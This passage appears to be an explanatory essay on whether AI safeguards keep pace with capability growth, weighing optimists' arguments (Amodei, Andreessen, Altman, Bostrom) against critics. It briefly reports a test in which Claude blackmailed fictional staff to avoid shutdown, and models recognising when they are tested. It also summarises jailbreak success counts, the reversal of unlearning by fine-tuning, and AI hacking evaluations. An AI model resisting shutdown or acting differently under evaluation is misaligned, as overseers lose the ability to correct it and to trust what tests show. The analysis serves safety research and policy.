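# Whether AI safeguards can keep pace with capability growth and support a prosperous future

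## What would it mean for safeguards to keep pace with AI capabilities?

AI safeguards are measures that reduce the likelihood or severity of harm from what AI systems can do. They range from training a chatbot to refuse to explain how to culture a pathogen to updating a hospital's software before an attacker finds the flaw. These AI systems are general-purpose, so one model can write software, summarise research and answer medical questions, and its developer soon replaces it with a stronger one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a government-commissioned survey of the evidence by over 100 experts, finds that such systems are already useful in healthcare, science and education, but that their full benefits will come only if people manage the risks. Much optimism about advanced AI rests on the expectation that risk management will improve about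 as fast as the models do. That expectation could mean at least three different things, so it has to be specified before anyone can check it.

### The basic terms

A *capability* is what an AI system can do when someone tries to get its best performance, while a propensity is how it tends to behave when nobody is pushing it. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. To measure capability, testers often remove a model's protections. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, did this when it had two OpenAI models attack the simulated network of a fictional company. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), the network had no human defenders and the models had none of the usual safeguards against assisting in an attack. One of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, solved the test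 in just over five hours without human help. AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", since the models might have done better with more time or better tools.

*Misuse* is harm that a person deliberately causes with the help of an AI system. *Misalignment* is an AI system pursuing aims or taking actions that its developers and users did not intend. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) observe in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that misuse can begin with a system working exactly as intended. The two problems therefore need different remedies. For example, a filter that detects requests for malicious code does little to stop a system from breaking into a computer while carrying out a harmless request.

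Developers rarely rely on a single safeguard. They train the model to refuse harmful requests, or remove dangerous material from its training data. Separate programs screen what users send and what the model returns. Access controls determine who can use the model or its riskiest functions, and protect its weights, the learned numbers that determine its output, from theft. Defences in society, such as patched software and hospitals that can run without their computers, limit the damage when the other safeguards fail. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) compares this arrangement to slices of Swiss cheese, where each slice has holes but a harmful request has to get through every slice.

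*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes how the filters around a model can let harmful behaviour through or get in the way of legitimate work as models and their uses change. Refusing every request would prevent misuse, but it would also make the model useless.

Most of these safeguards do not work for an *open-weight model*, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Its developer cannot recall it, and no company monitors how people use it. Protections inside the model do not last either. In their 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues cite research in which fewer than 100 training examples were enough to reverse "unlearning", a technique for making a model forget dangerous knowledge. Leaving that knowledge out of the original training data appears to hold up better. If developers do not do this, society has to rely on its own defences.

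*Residual risk* is the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. It depends on how many people attempt harm, how often they succeed and how bad the results are, so the quality of the safeguards only partly determines it.

### Three meanings of keeping pace

When a company says its safeguards have kept pace, it probably means that the protections on its newest model hold at release, so capable testers try to get forbidden help from the model and fail. Their main tool is the *jailbreak*, an input that gets a model to give output its safeguards should block. This meaning is the easiest to test, but it concerns one model at a time, and an attacker who fails with one model can try another. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a comparison from the research group FAR.AI, found that some companies' flagship models resisted every jailbreak in the test, while others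 could be broken quickly and cheaply.

A health minister or a bank regulator has more reason to ask whether society is ready before a capability spreads without protections. Open-weight models tend to match closed ones after a delay, called the *adaptation buffer*, which defenders can use to repair the systems the capability threatens. The AI Security Institute reports on its website that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well at hacking as frontier closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, compared with a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. These figures don't measure how much defenders repaired in that time.

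Safeguards can also be said to keep pace as long as the remaining risk stays below a level people accept. This is presumably what most people care about in the end, but it requires someone to set that level, and hardly anyone has. Developers' *safety frameworks* are policies that tie capability thresholds to required safeguards, but in 2025 Bengio and colleagues found that the field lacked clear methods for defining acceptable risk or linking capabilities to it. According to Inc. Russia's summary, AISI's directors told the British prime minister in a November 2026 letter that developers still decide for themselves how much danger is acceptable, and that outsiders often cannot check whether they stay within their own limits. AISI planned to publish draft voluntary standards within weeks.

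Safeguards can keep pace in one of these senses but not in another, as a hypothetical case shows. In January, a company releases Heron, a model that can find and exploit flaws in the controllers that run municipal water pumps. Heron refuses to do so for ordinary users, a separate filter screens its answers, and only vetted security firms get the full version. Outside testers try for months to get past these protections and fail. In June, another developer publishes an open-weight model with the same ability, and within days somebody circulates a copy that no longer refuses.

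The water utilities began replacing their controllers on the day Heron came out, but the job takes fourteen months, so they are exposed from June until the following March. Suppose the country was willing to accept five serious outages a year, and attacks now cause an expected twelve a year, or nine over the exposed months. Heron's developer can truthfully report that its safeguards held, but society was not ready in time, and the residual risk was well above the level the country had accepted.

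Residual risk can also stay low when safeguards fail. If nobody with the open-weight copy had wanted to attack a water utility, the risk might have stayed low despite the late repairs. If the utilities had replaced their controllers years before, a jailbreak of Heron would have embarrassed its developer but hurt very few people. Even a good safeguard can be inadequate at scale. A filter that stops 99.9% of ten million harmful requests still lets ten thousand through, and whether that is tolerable depends on what those requests contain.

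### Levels and rates

The phrase "keeping pace" brings to mind two runners and invites the question of who is faster. Safety depends at least as much on how far apart they already are. Sienicki and Sienicki set out the distinction with a simple identity. At time *t* the gap between capability and control is

*G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)*

Here *C_AI* stands for the consequential capabilities of AI systems in a specified deployment. *C_control* stands for the combined capacity of developers, governments, institutions and technical safeguards to evaluate, monitor, constrain and interrupt what those systems do. It covers prevention only; the authors treat recovery after a catastrophe separately. The gap's rate of change follows by taking the derivative of both sides:

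*dG/dt = dC_AI/dt − dC_control/dt*

The gap between capability and control widens whenever capability grows faster. The paper separately introduces a hypothetical boundary, *G_crit*, for judging whether control is adequate. Control falls short of what a particular deployment requires when the gap is at or above this boundary. The numbers below are invented, with the boundary at 20.

| Case | Capability, this year → next | Control, this year → next | Gap | Below the boundary of 20? |
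|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widening gap | 50 → 60 | 45 → 52 | 5 → 8 | Yes, in both years |
| Constant gap | 50 → 60 | 25 → 35 | 25 → 25 | No, in either year |
| Narrowing gap | 50 → 60 | 25 → 38 | 25 → 22 | No, in either year |

In the top row, control is falling behind capability, but the arrangement is still tolerable. In the middle row, control grows as fast as capability but was inadequate from the start. In the bottom row, control is catching up, but people remain unprotected until the gap has closed far enough. The rate still matters because it determines how long a margin lasts. If the gap in the top row keeps growing by three a year, it reaches the boundary in five years.

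Similarly, a delay in building a safeguard does not necessarily mean that anything has failed. Models may change every few months while a matching safeguard takes a year to build, but the old restrictions may cover the new behaviour, or the developer may hold the model back until the safeguard is ready. Sienicki and Sienicki are concerned when developers repeatedly deploy significant changes before anyone can assess or constrain the effects.

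The identity is not a finding, and the paper describes its equations as "not evidence that capabilities are actually outpacing control". Showing that they are would require measuring both on a common scale, and no such scale exists. Rescaling two unrelated indices to run from 0 to 1 does not make them comparable. A single control score could also mislead, because improvements in some areas can hide a serious weakness in another. Nor is the gap a probability of catastrophe. Estimating that would require a further argument about how weak control would lead to catastrophe and why nobody would stop it.

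Informed people nevertheless claim that control is falling behind. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the international report, told an interviewer in February 2026 that the pace of advances was "still much greater" than progress in managing the risks, as Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* records. This is an expert's judgement about rates, not a measurement. *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) makes a forecast about rates and a claim about the level of protection. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes the directors as believing, "though remain highly uncertain", that on the current course capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them. They also wrote that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques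 would be adequate for substantially more capable systems, which could be true even if progress in AI slowed.

AISI has unusually good access to the companies, so its judgement deserves weight. But Inc. Russia notes that much of the data behind the letter came from developers' internal assessments.

### Why the two sides are hard to compare

Researchers measure AI capability with exam questions, mathematics problems, hacking competitions, simulated networks and *time horizons*. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) argues that benchmarks degrade faster than researchers can replace them, because models reach the top of the scale, test questions leak into training data and developers optimise for the score. AISI's simulated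 network took five months to design, build and secure, and the institute reports that a model solved it the first time it was used.

A good test score can also be misleading, because a model may behave differently in the world than it did in tests before release. Bengio and colleagues call this an "evaluation gap." In one study they cite, researchers adjusted language models to sound warm and empathetic. The adjusted models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about the same on standard benchmarks as more reliable models. Some models can also distinguish tests from real use, so they could behave differently in each.

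Many laboratories report capability scores that outsiders can follow over time, but few such scores exist for safeguards. In their November 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues attribute the uncertainty about whether safeguards work to the limited availability of shared metrics and methods for evaluating how they mature and perform in the real world. This gap exists partly because developers release and replace models so quickly that researchers struggle to test safeguards under realistic conditions or collect systematic data. Secrecy adds to the problem. An OECD analysis of 20 organisations found that few disclosed their full methods or systematically checked whether their documented controls affected real outcomes.

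More data alone would not remove a deeper difficulty, which is that a safeguard's strength depends on who is attacking it. When Timm and colleagues attacked the model Grok 4.5, they found 63 widely effective jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations of known techniques, and 385 among 500 combinations that experts had put together. Any score for a model's safeguards therefore has to specify the attacker's skill, budget and number of attempts, and two laboratories that choose these differently will publish scores that nobody can compare.

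Their leaderboard is an attempt at a common measure. It counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds more than 75% of the time in at least one of five fields (four types of mass-casualty weapon, and cyberattack), and it estimates in dollars what an attacker would spend to find one. A price is a sensible unit because it lets people compare models and track changes, but it covers only part of the question. The tests leave out attacks that adapt to the target's replies, and the authors say that meeting their minimum standard does not guarantee a secure model. The price also reflects only protections at release, not whether water utilities have replaced their controllers. Computing the gap between safeguards and capabilities would require something like subtracting a jailbreak price in dollars from a time horizon in hours, and nobody knows how to do that.

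### The evidence dilemma

AI systems change quickly, while evidence about their risks, and about which remedies work, emerges slowly. Governments have to decide what to do in the meantime, a predicament Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Acting early may entrench rules that do nothing or do harm, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to the risks.

The authors trace the dilemma to gaps in scientific understanding and unequal access to information. Developers cannot reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and they keep much of what they know about their systems to themselves. According to Inc. Russia's summary of the AISI letter, access to information is becoming more unequal because companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before release and may never release some of them, so officials risk learning late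 what AI can do. Slow institutions add to the difficulty, as does competition, because a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to one that does not.

The international report has run into the same problem. Its first edition came out in January 2025, and its lead authors issued an interim update before the year ended. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that a single annual report could no longer capture the pace of change.

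The dilemma is least severe for protections on a new model, which a developer can test before release and revise within weeks. It is much worse for defences in society, which take longer to build. In the invented case, the utilities needed fourteen months and the unprotected copy appeared in June, so they would have had to start in April of the previous year, nine months before Heron came out. Nobody could have shown them a model that threatened their pumps at that point, so they would have been spending public money based on a forecast. If Heron had then turned out to be bad at hacking, critics could fairly have asked why the utilities replaced equipment that still worked.

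## How do optimists argue that advanced AI will go well?

The optimistic case for advanced AI rests on forecasts too, and it combines several claims that people tend to make in one breath. Taken separately, they are roughly these:

1. The benefits will be very large.
2. They will come soon, within years of the arrival of sufficiently capable AI.
3. Delay has victims, because people will die of diseases that AI could have helped to cure.
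4. People can reduce the risks through work that they can finish in time.
5. Nobody can stop or slow the technology, or trying to do so would make matters worse.

Only the claim that the risks can be reduced gives a reason to expect a good outcome. If the benefits are large and delay would cause deaths, people have good reason to want AI, but that doesn't make it safe. If nobody can stop the technology, people should make the best of it, but the result could still be terrible, as a fatalist who thinks the risks are unmanageable would expect.

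Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described the potential benefits of advanced AI in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) and its risks in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). The second essay adds a premise that is missing from the first.

### The benefits in *Machines of Loving Grace*

Amodei defines "powerful AI" as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, programming and mathematics. It can do whatever a person working remotely can do with a computer, and it can work on a task for weeks without supervision. It has no body, but it can operate laboratory equipment and give people instructions. Its developer can run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed, either on separate tasks or together. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In 2024 he thought it could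 arrive as early as 2026 or take much longer. His essay is about what would happen in the five to ten years after it arrives, whenever that is.

He doesn't think the country of geniuses would transform the world in days, because building hardware and running experiments take time. He also rejects the idea that it would add very little, a concern he credits to the economist Tyler Cowen and the journalist Matt Yglesias. He borrows an idea from economics to find a position in between. An air force needs both planes and pilots, so once it runs out of planes, another pilot adds almost nothing. The same idea applied to intelligence is the *marginal return to intelligence*, which is how much a bit more intelligence would help with a given task if everything else stayed the same.

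Amodei names five limits on what greater intelligence can achieve. Cells and animals grow at their own speed, no matter how intelligent the researcher is. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where there are many theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them. Some systems are chaotic, so even vastly more computing power extends predictions only slightly further ahead. Laws, habits and governments restrict the use of working technologies, as happened with nuclear power. The fifth limit is the laws of physics. Amodei expects AI to find ways around most of these limits over time, though never the laws of physics. For example, it could develop experiments on cells that replace experiments on animals.

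He applies this most fully to biology. He estimates that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of the field's progress, and that most of these discoveries are tools, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, genome sequencing and better microscopes. He thinks more intelligence would produce them much faster, for several reasons. The same few researchers often make several of them, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many came later than they could have. For example, biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but no one turned it into a general editing tool for another 25 years. The successful projects were often small and poorly funded. And many of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so a large number of AI systems could pursue them at once.

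From this he guesses that powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, and so deliver 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10. He calls this the "compressed 21st century". Medicine would reliably prevent and treat nearly all natural infectious diseases, cut cancer deaths by 95% or more, and prevent Alzheimer's, and people would live to about 150.

The history Amodei cites is suggestive, but it can be read in other ways. The long wait for CRISPR may show that nobody was clever enough to see its use, or that biologists lacked data and needed more sequenced genomes to work out what it did. His lifespan forecast is weaker still, because it extends a 20th-century rise in life expectancy from about 40 to 75. He acknowledges that most of that gain came from preventing early deaths, especially of children, rather than from slowing ageing.

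He is less confident about areas further from laboratory science. He expects neuroscience to speed up as much as the rest of biology, and thinks most mental illness could become curable. He is less sure that AI can end poverty, because of corruption, weak institutions and people who refuse treatment. His "dream scenario" is 20% annual growth in poor countries, which he says would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's current income per person in 5 to 10 years. Even without population growth, that rate would raise an income of $2,000 per person to only about $5,000 after five years, and to about $12,400 after ten. On peace and governance, he sees no strong reason to think AI favours democracy, since it also improves propaganda and surveillance. He says he lacks clear answers on work and meaning, the last of his five areas.

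Amodei describes how things could go well but does not argue that they will. He says at the outset that he is describing a world in which "everything goes right", and near the end he admits that he doesn't know whether it is realistic. His account of what limits intelligence also assumes that the AI is safe. He writes that an aligned AI would not want to break laws or harm people to get results faster, and that a misaligned one would bring the discussion back to risk. The essay therefore supports the claims that the benefits are large and could come soon, but it leaves open whether people will survive to see them.

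### How fast can intelligence become medicine?

A common objection to the compressed century is that experiments, clinical trials and institutions already set the speed of medical progress, so better thinking would not help much. A simple calculation shows its force. Suppose a project requires *D* years of thinking and design and *W* years of waiting for cells, animals and patients. If AI makes the thinking *s* times as fast, the overall speed-up is

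*(D + W) / (D/s + W)*

The overall speedup can never exceed *(D + W)/W*, however large *s* becomes. If a drug takes four years of thinking (*D*) and six years of waiting (*W*), AI that thinks a hundred times as fast (*s* = 100) cuts the total from ten years to just over six. Finishing the project in one year would require less waiting. Running a hundred projects side by side would produce more drugs, but none would be ready before year six.

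Amodei accepts that some waiting is unavoidable, so he doubts that anyone could fit 100 years of progress into one. But he has in mind a "virtual biologist" that could shorten the waiting by designing and directing experiments and inventing new methods, while he thinks critics picture AI as a tool for analysing data. He also argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. Detecting a few extra months of survival takes a huge study, but a large effect shows up quickly and regulators approve the drug faster. Covid vaccines won approval in nine months. If a drug could go from start to finish in about a year, and researchers needed only a few attempts in sequence, a transformation within a decade would be possible.

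This answer works better for some diseases than for others. Five successive rounds fit within Amodei's timetable if each takes one year, but not if each takes three. A strong effect shortens a trial only if untreated people develop the disease quickly. Covid infected many volunteers within months. A perfect drug for preventing Alzheimer's, given to healthy 50-year-olds, would look no better than a placebo for years, because hardly any of them would have developed the disease by then even without it. Researchers would need to measure a reliable early sign of the disease instead. Amodei recognises this problem for ageing, where he thinks good biological markers may be the most important missing tool. He notes that people might double the human lifespan within the decade and not yet know it.

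Institutions also slow the spread of treatments after approval. Amodei notes that people generally use new medicines once they exist, unlike some other technologies, but he expects perhaps half of the health benefits to reach the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years. The compressed century looks most plausible for treatments with fast, visible effects and least plausible for prevention and longevity, the subjects of some of his most striking promises.

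Benjamin Riley, founder of the venture Cognitive Resonance, disputes an earlier step in this argument. In The Verge's *Large language mistake*, he argues that systems such as ChatGPT and Claude are fundamentally models of language, which find correlations between words and predict what comes next. Research on the brain suggests that language is not the same as intelligence, so, as Futurism summarises his view, companies cannot reach general intelligence by building on language models. If Riley is right, language models will not produce the country of geniuses, so it hardly matters how much intelligence would speed up biology.

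Riley's argument extends findings about human brains to machines. *The Larger Language Mistake*, by the pseudonymous blogger rollofthedice2, disputes that neuroscience rules out thinking or understanding in language models. People can think without language, but this doesn't show that a system trained on language can't learn to solve problems. Amodei's definition also allows for a different architecture. The OpenAI model took over the AI Security Institute's simulated network without human help, which counts against a strict reading of Riley's claim whether or not one calls it intelligence. These systems may still do well on tasks with clear, checkable goals and much less well at choosing which biological question to ask, which would slow the benefits but not refute the idea of powerful AI.

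### The missing premise in *The Adolescence of Technology*

The 2026 essay keeps the same definition of powerful AI, but Amodei now asks the reader to imagine being a national security adviser when 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appear somewhere in the world around 2027. He then goes through five classes of risk and proposes defences for each.

*Autonomy risks* arise if AI systems themselves pursue harmful aims. Amodei rejects the view that training will inevitably make them seek power, but he sees a real possibility that they will behave dangerously, because developers can't reliably predict what training produces. He proposes training models on a written statement of values and character, studying their internal workings for signs of deception, monitoring them in use and publishing what goes wrong, and passing laws that require other companies to be equally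 open.

*Misuse for destruction* worries him most in biology. He argues that the few people now able to release a plague are mostly trained scientists with careers to lose, while people who want to kill at random usually lack the skill. AI could give them that skill. By mid-2025, Anthropic's measurements suggested that language models might already be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. He wants companies to back up refusal training with output filters, which account for close to 5% of the cost of running some Anthropic models, and governments to require DNA synthesis companies to screen customers' orders. He expects less from vaccines and other biological defences, because pathogens spread on their own while people have to organise a response. He is more hopeful about defending against cyberattacks. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform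 Ethereum, puts much more emphasis on building defensive technology first, an approach he calls defensive acceleration.

*Misuse for seizing power* is the risk that governments or companies use autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, propaganda or superior strategy to dominate others. China's ruling party concerns him most, but he also worries about democracies and AI companies, including his own. He would deny China advanced chips and the equipment to make them. He would give democracies AI for their defence but prohibit them from using it for mass surveillance or propaganda at home. He would also build an international taboo against the worst abuses.

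For *economic disruption*, including mass unemployment and extreme concentrations of wealth, he suggests better data on job losses, help for displaced employees, philanthropy and progressive taxation. He describes these as ways to gain time. The last class, *indirect effects*, covers problems nobody can yet foresee, such as the side effects of radical changes to human biology or a general loss of purpose. He mainly hopes that people can use trustworthy AI to anticipate these problems, which only works if the defences against autonomy risks have already succeeded.

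Amodei then states the premise his earlier essay left out. He believes people can overcome the risks if they act "decisively and carefully", and would "even say our odds are good", though he doesn't put a number on them. He is encouraged by the thousands of researchers working on the problem, companies willing to pay for safeguards, the first transparency laws in California and New York, and public concern. These are reasons to think the work has begun, but they don't show that it will be finished before powerful AI arrives, which he thinks could happen within one or two years.

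According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, Amodei's optimism depends on AI leaders and governments being candid with the public and taking the threats more seriously than they do now. Yet he writes in his essay that American policymakers have largely rejected even chip controls and modest regulation. In a later post, he wrote that AI could go from an amusing toy to the full country of geniuses in the years it can take Congress to act. Some of his own evidence therefore suggests that this condition was not yet being met.

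Quartz says the essay also reads as a positioning statement, in which a billionaire asks society to restrain a technology his company is racing to build. That is a fair reason to check his claims about Anthropic's safeguards against outside tests, but it is little evidence about whether the essay's premises are true. A company trying only to sell its products would presumably not list itself among the threats.

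### Why he thinks stopping is unrealistic

Amodei calls the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He argues that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that if one company declined to build it, others would do so almost as fast. He thinks authoritarian countries would carry on even if every company in the democracies stopped, and he sees no way to persuade them to stop because the military and economic benefits are so large and nobody could enforce an agreement.

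He does see room for "a slight moderation". He argues that democratic countries can delay authoritarian rivals for a few years by withholding chips and chip-making equipment, and use some of that lead to build AI more carefully. He doubts the lead could last longer, because China will eventually make its own chips.

This plan is in slight tension with Amodei's case against an agreement. He says no meaningful enforcement mechanism exists, but he also calls chips and chipmaking tools the greatest bottleneck to powerful AI. If a small group of countries can control the supply tightly enough to hold back a rival, they might also be able to use that control to verify a mutual slowdown, at least for those few years. He could reply that China would never accept terms that left its rivals in charge of the supply. That objection would be political, and China's position might change if both governments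 became frightened enough.

### More confident forms of optimism

The optimism of Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, depends much less on safety work. In his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, he argues that AI is computer code that people build, own and control, so the fear that it will develop goals and kill everyone is a category error. He accepts that bad people will misuse AI, but thinks existing laws cover most of what they might do and that defenders can use AI too. He worries most that China will dominate the technology.

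Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of October 2023 argues that slowing AI will cause deaths, and likens the preventable ones to murder. Cancer kills roughly ten million people a year, so if AI could prevent 95% of those deaths, as Amodei thinks possible, getting there a year late would result in more than nine million deaths. But this calculation assumes that slowing AI would postpone the cure by a year, and it ignores the chance that going faster causes a disaster. The philosopher Nick Bostrom examines this trade-off by asking how different launch dates for advanced AI would affect the life expectancy of people alive today.

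There is evidence against the claim that AI has no dangerous aims of its own. Amodei describes a laboratory test in which Claude, told that it was about to be shut down, sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees in charge of the decision, and he says that other developers' models often did the same. The test was artificial, but it undermines the idea that software does only what people ask of it. Critics also dispute Andreessen's forecasts about benefits. Riley interviewed Adam Becker, whose book examines the predictions of technology billionaires, and reports his conclusion that the predictions of Andreessen and others rest on wild assumptions and misunderstandings of basic science. Becker says the same of some people who fear AI.

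Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, holds a view closer to Amodei's than to Andreessen's. *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025) argues that the takeoff to superintelligence has already begun but will feel manageable, because people quickly get used to each new advance. Altman expects intelligence and energy to become abundant in the 2030s. He says developers first have to solve the alignment problem, which he describes as making AI systems act on what people collectively want over the long term, and should then make superintelligence widely available. The essay gives little reason to think alignment will be solved before the systems that require it exist.

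The three authors therefore rely on the five claims to very different degrees:

| Claim | Amodei | Andreessen | Altman |
|---|---|---|---|
| The benefits are very large | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| They come soon | Within 5–10 years of powerful AI | Sets no firm timetable | Largely in the 2030s |
| Delay has victims | Follows from his forecasts, but he does not rest his case on it | Central to his case | Not part of the argument |
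| People can reduce the risks in time | Yes, if they act decisively | Needs little new work, since he denies that AI has aims of its own | Takes it as a task to complete first |
| Restraint is unavailable or worse | Yes, apart from a slight slowdown | Yes, because China would win | The takeoff has already begun |

### Mowshowitz's critique

Amodei's version is the easiest to accept because it admits the danger and makes its optimism conditional. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that it is still too optimistic, though he thinks Amodei's essay is good in many ways and agrees with him about chip exports. Mowshowitz thinks Amodei underrates what happens after powerful AI arrives. He doesn't accuse Amodei of underrating the speed of progress before then, since he himself gives powerful AI less than a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2027.

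Mowshowitz thinks the essay treats AI as if it more or less stopped improving once it reached the level of a country of geniuses. But the geniuses would presumably work on AI, improve themselves rapidly and solve robotics. In that case, a plan for several years of coexistence with them would cover a period that never occurs. Amodei anticipated part of this in 2024, when he wrote that AI would probably help build better AI, but that shortages of things other than intelligence would eventually limit the effect. In 2026 he warned that AI might be only one or two years from building its successor on its own, and that this feedback loop could give one country a runaway lead.

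Those statements are compatible if the shortages affect some kinds of work much more than others. Many AI experiments run on computers, while experiments in biology have to wait for living things. But the limits that Amodei uses to explain why cures take years also apply to many defences, since vaccines need trials, hospitals need new equipment and legislatures have to vote. Capabilities could therefore advance much faster than protections. His argument against expecting instant transformation, if it succeeds, also makes it harder to show that society can prepare in time.

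Mowshowitz also accuses Amodei of misrepresenting people who are more worried than he is. Amodei claims their argument assumes an AI obsessed with a single narrow goal. Mowshowitz replies that power is useful for almost any set of goals, so the number of goals makes no difference.

He quotes another critic, Harlan Stewart, who argues that Anthropic has reversed the burden of proof. In 2023 the company said that developers should act as if they might be in a pessimistic scenario unless they had sufficient evidence that they were not. In the 2026 essay, Amodei says there is a decent chance that much stronger action will become necessary, but only if there is stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger. This is the evidence dilemma again, with the added worry that premature rules would provoke a backlash. Waiting is sensible only if clear warnings come before serious harm. They may not, since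 Amodei himself reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could sometimes recognise when it was being tested.

Mowshowitz's most practical objection is that the essay doesn't discuss building the capacity to slow AI development later if the evidence calls for it. He suspects Amodei felt unable to raise the subject in public. The omission is a problem even if Amodei is right about everything else, because governments that have never worked out how to slow AI development could not do it at short notice. By September 2026 Amodei had moved some way towards his critics, and he called on AI companies to coordinate how fast they advance in *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

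## How can large benefits be weighed against a chance of catastrophe?

Amodei thinks the odds are good and Andreessen thinks delay causes deaths, but neither works out how much risk the benefits would justify. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) tries to do so with a series of simple models. He doesn't define superintelligence precisely, but for his purposes it is roughly AI that far outperforms people in almost every field.

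He argues that doing without superintelligence isn't safe either. About 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, and everyone now alive will eventually die too. He therefore thinks the choice is like that of a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation. The operation could kill the patient within hours, but without it the disease probably will before long. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette because anyone who refuses to play that game is unharmed.

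The result depends heavily on whose interests count. A *person-affecting view* counts only people who already exist, while an *impersonal view* also counts people who may or may not come to exist. Bostrom adopts the person-affecting view in this paper, without claiming it is correct. On that view, human extinction is terrible because some eight billion people would die early, but the absence of later generations doesn't make it worse.

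### The break-even risk

Suppose the average person has 40 years left to live without superintelligence. With it, suppose medicine can keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. About 0.07% of people that age die each year, and if the rate never rose, they would live another 1,400 years on average. Launching superintelligence also has a probability *x* of killing everyone immediately. It raises life expectancy if

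*(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40*

which means that *x* has to be below about 97%. If superintelligence would extend the remaining 40 years only to 60, the same calculation gives a cut-off of about 33%.

Bostrom's general formula uses death rates. If a fraction *m* of people die each year and the rate stays constant, life expectancy is 1/*m*, so 40 years corresponds to a death rate of 2.5%. Let *m0* and *m1* be the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and let *q0* and *q1* be the quality of a year of life before and after. Launching immediately is then better than never launching if

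*x < 1 − (q0 × m1) / (q1 × m0)*

The cut-offs rise with both the length and the quality of life after the launch:

| Quality of life afterwards | Cut-off if people live 60 more years | Cut-off if they live 1,400 more years |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 33.3% | 97.1% |
| Twice as good | 66.7% | 98.6% |
| Ten times as good | 93.3% | 99.7% |

The arithmetic is correct, but it compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Few people want either, so it is more useful to ask how long to wait. Bostrom notes that even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a global ban, seem to favour building superintelligence eventually.

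### When waiting pays

Let *P* be the probability of catastrophe if the launch happened today, and suppose safety research reduces it by a fraction *k* each year. Waiting a year lowers the risk by *kP*. Since a successful launch gives people 1/*m1* years of life, that reduction is worth *kP*/*m1* years on average. People also get to live through the year itself. But a fraction *m0* of them die before the launch, and each of those loses the (1 − *P*)/*m1* years that launching would have offered on average. Waiting therefore pays while

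*kP/m1 + 1 > m0(1 − P)/m1*

Multiplying both sides by *m1* and moving one term gives a simpler rule:

*kP > m0(1 − P) − m1*

This is equivalent to waiting as long as *P* is above *(m0 − m1)/(m0 + k)*, and launching once it falls to that level.

For example, suppose the death rates are Bostrom's, 1/40 before the launch and 1/1,400 after it, and the starting risk is 40% and falls by 10% of its current value each year. The threshold is then about 19%, which the risk takes about seven years to reach. Bostrom's appendix treats safety progress as continuous, which gives a slightly more precise answer of 7.3 years, with a risk of 18.6% at launch. His table of waiting times has no column for a starting risk of 40%, but the appendix formula reproduces the entries for 20% (8.1 months) and 50% (9.4 years). *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* lists a wait of 14.3 years for a 95% risk that falls by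 1% a year, which appears to be a mistake, since its formula gives about 31.

In the example, waiting raises life expectancy from 840 years to about 957. About one in six people alive today would die during the wait, and everyone else would then face nearly a one-in-five chance of dying at the launch. Reducing that risk to 1% would take 35 years, by which time more than half of today's population would have died. That longer wait would lower life expectancy to about 600 years, compared with 840 for an immediate launch.

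The table shows how the speed of safety progress affects both the risk at which launching becomes worthwhile, which is calculated from the formula, and Bostrom's waiting times for a starting risk of 50%.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch once the risk is at or below | Wait, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None |
| 1% | 69% | None |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years |
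| 90% | 1.0% | 1.7 years |
| 99% | 0.5% | 11.9 months |

In this model, both very slow and very fast progress in safety research lead to an early launch, but for opposite reasons. If the research hardly helps, people die during the wait while the risk barely falls, so it is better to launch now. If it helps enormously, the risk soon becomes tiny and there is no reason to wait longer. The longest waits come at rates of progress in between. An early launch therefore doesn't mean that things are going well. At 1% progress, it means accepting a roughly even chance that everyone dies, because waiting would do little to reduce it.

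### If capability keeps growing

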